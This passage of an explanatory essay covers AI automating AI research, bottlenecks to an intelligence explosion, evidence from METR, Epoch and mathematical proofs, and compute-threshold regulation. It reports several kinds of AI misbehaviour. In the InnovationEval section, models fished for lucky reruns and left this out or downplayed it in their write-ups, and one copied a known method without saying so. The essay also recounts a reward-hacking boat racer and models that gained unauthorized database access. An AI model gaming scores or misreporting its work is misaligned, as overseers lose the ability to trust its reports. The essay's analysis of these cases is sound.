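Those estimates of $r$ come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which let researchers run more and larger experiments. With a fixed number of chips, progress might slow. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the answer was clear, and learn more from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If chips became scarce and research labor plentiful, the field might even move to methods that need less trial and error, which would itself be a paradigm shift.

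These replies work best for methods whose small tests predict their large-scale results, and are less convincing for innovations that may look useless until they are tried at scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that progress might be half as fast with training compute held constant, which would halve $r$. If $r$ fell from 1.4 to 0.7, each round would take 35% longer than the last, instead of 18% less time. This fits Forethought's earlier estimate for 2017 to 2025, in which holding compute fixed cut the gain by about half on a logarithmic scale. Forethought therefore thinks the limit on training compute could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion, whatever happens with data.

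It treats data as less of a problem. Better software gets the same ability from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, so they don't need a growing supply. Improving the data's quality is harder, because experts' worked examples and practice tasks built from existing software help less once AI is better than the people who made them. AI would then have to create better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking for longer.

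Forethought expects this handicap to be about the same in every round. If all three rounds of the accelerating toy case took 50% longer, they would last 3, 2.25 and 1.7 months, so progress would be slower but would still accelerate. But if the factor by which the handicap lengthens a round grew by a third each time, the rounds would stop getting shorter.

The most important limit for a new learning algorithm is what Forethought calls the paradigm tax. LLMs know the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs, but they would have nothing like that for a method an AI had just invented. An AI might therefore match people at research on existing methods but do worse than them on methods it invented. It could write a large and varied set of examples for its successors to learn from, but that would be expensive. If developers avoided unfamiliar methods because of the expense,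 they might miss the best ones.

Forethought thinks companies can manage these data problems, partly by making AI learn from less data, and would be surprised if they made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. But the new paradigm is what is supposed to let AI learn from less data, so an LLM would have to develop its replacement while still learning in the old way. LLMs already learn quickly from material in their input, so one might manage this by keeping the relevant papers and code there, as long as the new method wasn't too large to fit or too strange to learn that way.

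### Improving a method that people already have

The loop needs AI that can do all of the research, and so far AI does part of it. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic working with internal data to measure how much AI helps with research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

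Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI has added about 0.8 and everything else 0.2.

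Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, although Anthropic redacted that analysis too. A doubled pace is also weak evidence about whether $r$ is above 1, because the model assumes a fixed supply of chips and no human researchers, and neither is true of Anthropic.

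METR also ran a small experiment in which participants had eight working hours to make a training script run faster. It randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was only a pilot, but random assignment makes it easier to attribute the difference to the AI. The task had a known goal, and success could be measured by timing the script.

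OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, shows that AI agents are much better at some research tasks than others. In October, the company's agents completed without assistance an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI had reported in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't increase as fast as measures such as the amount of code written.

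Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and organizational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). These statements are hard to reconcile, unless the help grew a great deal in a few weeks or the company and Kavukcuoglu were using different standards.

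The companies use different indexes, so we can't compare their results precisely. I put the most weight on METR's estimate because METR is an outside group that had access to internal data, but its range is wide, from 1.3 to 3. All these figures describe work on LLMs, where researchers already know what they are trying to improve.

In AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" experiment, an AI agent repeatedly alters the code that trains a small language model. The agent's improvements included adjusting a training method's constants and changing the random seed, where any gain is little more than luck. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes Karpathy as saying that the adjustments are real but that this is not yet novel, groundbreaking research. The agents also seemed to him "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

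### Inventing a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test of invention that Epoch AI designed. An AI agent has to invent a way of training LLMs that improves on a strong existing method by as much as a recent human invention did. The agent hasn't seen the human invention and has no internet access. It must come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

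The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary training on checkable problems, a failed attempt gets a low score that doesn't show which of its thousands of tokens caused the failure. Often more information is available. If a program crashes, for example, the error message may identify the faulty line. SDPO shows the model this message together with its attempt and measures how the message changes the probability the model assigns to each token. Training then moves the model toward those better-informed probabilities, so it gets a correction for every token instead of one score for the whole attempt.

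Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, which cost thousands of dollars. An invention's score is its gain over the existing method as a percentage of SDPO's gain. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an invention that scored 51.5 would get 15%.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that followed the task's rules. Even that part seems to have come from earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Epoch's full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026). Owen and Bye consider its technique a failure.

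Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, whose results vary by chance, and benefited from the lucky ones. The best of ten such runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical result, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. Both models also described their mechanisms at length without making clear that these did little or weren't new.

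Newer models did better, but their scores are harder to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial copy of SDPO. It never mentioned the method in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. A model could therefore score high by remembering SDPO instead of inventing it, or score low because it knew the idea but couldn't make it work.

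Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper to read, and the model still fell short of the original result. At least part of the difficulty is therefore in implementing an idea, so Fable 5's 2% doesn't measure its ability to come up with one. A model might think of something as good as SDPO and abandon it because of a bug.

The test covers one invention, which is modest compared with the transformer. A new paradigm should be harder to find, so the failures are stronger evidence. But the comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because Epoch chose a human project that had succeeded, and nobody gave human teams the same task and budget to see how many would fail. A company could also run the search many times. If each attempt had a 1% chance of finding something as good as SDPO, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Somebody would then have to identify the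 real invention among dozens of write-ups that all sounded successful.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers hadn't been published, so the agents couldn't have memorized them. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article about the two cases, argues that most earlier tests provide little evidence about open-ended research because they use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges had their own views of what a good answer looked like. Still, the result is consistent with Epoch's finding that good engineering doesn't guarantee good research.

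### What the mathematical proofs add

AI seems much more original in mathematics. Two proofs from late 2026 go beyond what the mathematician Terence Tao once described as "knocking off the easiest of the problems" among a long list of neglected ones.

On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. The proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless fast methods also exist for a huge class of other hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according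 to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude. He guided the approach at first, but says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

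These results rule out the idea that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out. Generations of mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Moshkovitz is as well placed as anyone to recognize a new construction in her own field. Anyone who thinks AI can't invent a learning algorithm now needs a reason that doesn't also apply to mathematics.

The best reason is that work in mathematics can be checked much better. Mathematicians had stated both problems exactly, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. When a step fails, Lean shows where. Nobody has stated exactly what it means to learn as well as a person. A training run also gives a noisy score that may not hold at a larger scale, and a bad score doesn't show which part of a design was wrong. Sol and Fable 5 could raise their scores by repeating runs, but Lean rejects a false proof however many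 times it is submitted.

The difference is one of degree, because researchers can automatically test many of the abilities they want. A program can measure how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar game and how well it remembers that game after learning fifty others. Forethought suggests developing a learning method on some computer tasks and then testing it on very different ones. It expects good methods to transfer, as AlphaZero's did from chess to Go and the transformer did from text to images. A method that passed many such tests would probably be valuable even if no single test captured human-level learning.

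How useful this would be depends largely on how much computation each test takes. The data center that Lee described, at about $1.5\times10^{20}$ FLOP per second, could run 13 million tests a day if each took $10^{18}$ FLOP. AI systems would then have a great advantage over people, because they could examine every result. If each test took $10^{24}$ FLOP, a human lifetime's worth by the middle estimate, the data center could run only 13 a day. AI systems would then have to choose their experiments about as carefully as people do, and faster thinking would help less.

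Tests that take little compute wouldn't be enough if a design did nothing until all its parts were in place, because nearly every candidate would score zero. A proof also fails if a necessary step is missing, but AI has found proofs without testing every possible argument. It could draw on a large mathematical literature that showed which kinds of argument tend to work. Neuroscience and machine learning also have large literatures, but researchers in those fields agree much less about which ideas would help.

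I think the proofs make it considerably more likely that AI could come up with the central idea for a new paradigm, particularly if someone can turn part of the problem into mathematics. Epoch's test is better evidence about the whole job, which also includes getting the idea to work and judging honestly whether it does. The models that failed without seeing the paper are already behind the newest ones, so this evidence could go out of date as quickly as Tao's remark did.

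### Does it matter who finds it?

Byrnes thinks LLMs will only be research tools, which may help people look for the next paradigm but won't discover it for them. The tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues support him so far. The proofs count against him, because an AI that outpaces a professional mathematician on a famous problem is doing more than a tool normally does. He made his prediction in 2025, when there was much less evidence of original work by LLMs.

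Byrnes also replies that the danger after the shift would be the same whoever found the new method. This seems right about the method, because a learning algorithm behaves the same way and needs the same chips whether a person or an LLM wrote it. But the circumstances could differ a good deal. An AI search might find the algorithm years before people would have, most likely inside a company with enough chips to run the search. The LLM that found it could also do much of the tuning and testing, which he already expects to be brief.

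## What would a sudden arrival mean for safety and regulation?

Governments can test or restrict an AI system only if they know about it. Current laws mostly identify risky systems by how much compute developers used to train them. This works reasonably well for LLMs, because the most capable ones have usually used the most compute. If a new learning algorithm could produce a highly capable system with little compute, these laws could miss it.

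### What the thresholds cover

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows that this threshold still applied on July 27, 2026, when amendments to the Act took effect. Developers must notify the European Commission themselves within two weeks of reaching the threshold, according to the Service Desk's *Article 52*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover.

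California's threshold is $10^{26}$ training operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026). A draft federal bill from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

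A stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and monitor it from $10^{22}$ FLOP, an amount 16 H100 chips could reach in about a week. The table compares these thresholds with three earlier estimates of how much compute it might take to train a human-level system.

| Estimate | FLOP | EU threshold | California threshold | Draft treaty |
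|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | $10^{21}$ | 10,000 times below | 100,000 times below | Too small to monitor |
| A human lifetime, middle estimate | $10^{24}$ | 10 times below | 100 times below | At the limit for a ban |
| An inefficient early version | $10^{27}$ | 100 times above | 10 times above | Banned |

The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold as a systemic risk because of what it can do, and it can also change the threshold. But it would first have to learn that the model existed. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. Byrnes expects that nobody will deploy the new kind of AI, even inside a company, before it is powerful enough to take over.

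So far, France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to spare local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. In April 2026, tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold, and the Commission had not committed to updating it, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Raising the threshold makes sense for tracking the largest LLMs, but it would make a low-compute method more likely to fall below it.

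California's definitions could also exclude a new paradigm for reasons other than compute. The law covers only models trained on a "broad data set", and a system that learned entirely from its own actions might not qualify. A company like Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product yet, would probably avoid the heaviest duties because it has little revenue. Legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future, which might require further legislation.

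### Tens of thousands of builders or a handful

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that once the new method is known and developed, tens of thousands of actors worldwide will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He therefore thinks that knowing where all the giant data centers are and what they are running would help governments only slightly. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also concludes that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

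If the new method's advantage instead grows with scale, as the transformer's did, only a few rich laboratories could build the first dangerous system. They would need data centers that governments can find, and their training runs would probably exceed the existing thresholds.

Both pictures could be right at different times. Suppose the first human-level system takes $10^{27}$ FLOP to train. Efficiency would have to improve a millionfold before Byrnes's gaming card was enough. *The Closing Window* cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold improvement a year, so this would take between a little over three years and almost 13. Governments would then have some years to deal with only a few companies before thousands of people had the technology. They won't have those years if the first version already runs on ten chips.

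### Would a cap on compute prevent the discovery?

Governments could also try to slow the search for new methods by limiting the compute available to researchers. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated how much difference this would make. He listed 36 innovations that developers used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used for the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

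He then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps on computation or hardware. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting them to eight H100s. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation and the researchers didn't have to train a full model to test them. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. One method for dividing a model's training among many chips took almost no computation to test but required about as much hardware as 50 H100s.

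The experiments in the transformer paper took a total of $4\times10^{19}$ FLOP, which eight H100s running at 40% of full speed could do in about three and a half hours. People could therefore have invented the transformer under a very strict cap on computing power, but they couldn't have trained GPT-3 and might never have learned how valuable the design was.

Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and follow-up work that tested the innovations at larger scales, so his figures understate the compute that innovation required. On the other hand, researchers working under a cap would waste less compute. He also found that the compute used to develop new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that used a negligible amount. If that continued, the median would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028, and caps at that level might slow progress. But this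 trend is based on additions to a mature method, so it is weak evidence about how much compute researchers need while they are still testing a new method on toy problems.

Barnett thinks it plausible that a cap on compute would push researchers toward methods that need less of it, which would be the hardest to control. He concludes that caps must be combined with other measures, such as legal frameworks. The draft treaty would restrict research on algorithms directly. Byrnes thinks it's a waste of time to discuss regulating people who play with toy models and post the results online, because governments are so unlikely to do it.

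### Rules based on what a system can do

The main prohibition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is based on what an AI system can do, not on a compute threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. Individuals who violated the act could face up to 20 years in prison.

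The bill also bans "precursor" traits, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it lists six, and a system with just one would be illegal to develop, own, fund or use. One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Reason objects that the ban would cover existing AI, since the sponsors themselves said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in the present Congress. Casar has since proposed a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

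Rules of this kind apply equally to a system trained on one gaming card and one trained in a giant data center. Their weakness is timing, because developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start it but find out what a system can do only by building it. An untrained copy of a brain-like algorithm would have none of the listed abilities. A court might decide that two weeks of training counts as an easy modification, but an inspector would still have to pick out the dangerous untrained program from thousands of harmless toy models.

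Dario Amodei's proposals focus on the leading companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei called in September for outside evaluators and a waiver of antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

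The 60-day wait would directly slow a loop in which each LLM helps design its successor. It would do much less in Byrnes's scenario, where a few people could finish the work without help from the AI. Even at a leading company, 60 days might be too short if testers first had to invent tests for an unfamiliar kind of system. Outside testing looks more useful, especially if testers can see research results as well as finished models. They could then notice a new method while it was still weak, if they had access to the company developing it.

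### Would safety work on LLMs carry over?

Adam Marblestone thinks the brain's built-in goals may be what AI lacks, but that a brain-based paradigm "might be pretty dangerous". He told Transformer that companies may have "dodged a bullet" by commercializing models trained on human text. An LLM learns an approximation of people's values from their writing, and developers can then adjust it to be honest and helpful. A system that learns only from reward starts without those values.

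In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, researchers wanted the program to finish the race but rewarded it for points, which came from hitting targets along the way. The program drove in circles, hitting targets over and over. Suppose finishing takes two minutes and earns 1,000 points, while circling earns 60 points every four seconds. Circling for two minutes would then earn 1,800 points. A program trained to copy human players would probably have finished the race, because people understand that finishing is the goal.

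Other safety methods also rely on features of LLMs. Supervisors can read an LLM's chain of reasoning because it is mostly in ordinary language, but nothing would lead a system that never learned from human text to reason in English. Testers also examine models whose weights stay fixed after training. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026), a paper on regulating brain-inspired AI, notes that current frameworks assume weights are static and that developers can keep a record of them. If a system kept learning after its release, the results of earlier tests would describe it less accurately over time.

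Byrnes expects the new paradigm to be much more prone to scheming and deception than LLMs, and thinks researchers need to do the safety work far in advance. Some existing work should still be useful, such as protecting model weights from theft or testing systems in sealed environments. The contrast with LLMs is weakening because developers increasingly train them on rewards. Training on human text has not made LLMs safe, either. Ziosi notes that models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Marblestone's argument is best understood as a claim about the starting point, and that claim is probably right.

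### The case that a new paradigm could be safer

Some alternatives might be easier to control than LLMs. People could follow how the old symbolic systems reached a decision, because those systems applied rules that people had written. But they were also limited and broke easily, and people might no longer be able to follow the decisions of a more capable version as its rules multiplied.

Yann LeCun has argued that planning with a world model could be safer because designers can build limits into the system's objectives. A designer could have the V-JEPA 2 robot, for example, choose the action $a$ that minimizes

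$$C_{\text{goal}}(a)+\lambda\,C_{\text{harm}}(a)$$

where the first term measures the predicted distance from the goal, the second measures predicted harm, and a large $\lambda$ makes harm count for more. An LLM has no comparable place to put such a limit. But the system would be only as safe as its predictions and its definition of harm, and the boat race shows how easily designers can write down the wrong objective.

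Byrnes says almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful describes the work in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He thinks these researchers are sincere but mistaken, and that they will persuade others too.

Byrnes sees the same problem in campaigns to pause AI. Most of them criticize LLMs, so a researcher working on a replacement can agree with the criticism and present the new work as the solution. Byrnes considers that work more dangerous than LLMs, so he fears the campaigns will end up supporting it. Campaigners could reduce this risk by targeting dangerous abilities, as the Sanders bill does, instead of a particular technology. His objection depends on his view that LLMs won't reach superintelligence. If they can, campaigners are right to put pressure on LLM companies.

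### Signs to watch for

Researchers can already look for several kinds of evidence that would make a breakthrough more or less likely.

| What to watch | Evidence for a coming breakthrough | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Performance at equal compute | A new method beats well-tuned transformers at several sizes, by a growing factor | Its lead shrinks as the models get larger |
| Data needed | A general system learns unfamiliar skills from a few hours of practice | It needs thousands of similar examples |
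| Lasting learning | A system keeps its old skills after months of learning new ones on the job | It relies on saved notes or forgets |
| Brain research | A simulation of the cortex does something commercially useful | Simulations remain toy models |
| Progress in LLMs | They stall on open-ended work while another method improves | They learn to do it with modest additions |

The first sign is the easiest to measure. A new method might be twice as efficient as a transformer at $10^{18}$ FLOP, four times as efficient at $10^{19}$ and eight times at $10^{20}$. If the advantage kept doubling at that rate, it would reach 256 times at the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. Eight H100s could do the three training runs for one method in about ten hours, so outsiders could check a published claim in a few days. For a fair comparison, they would need to give both methods the same data and equally careful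 tuning.

The warning would be most useful if the method still needed a large data center to become dangerous, because governments would know which companies to watch. If it needed only a few chips, thousands of other people would see the same published test as regulators and learn that the method was worth copying.
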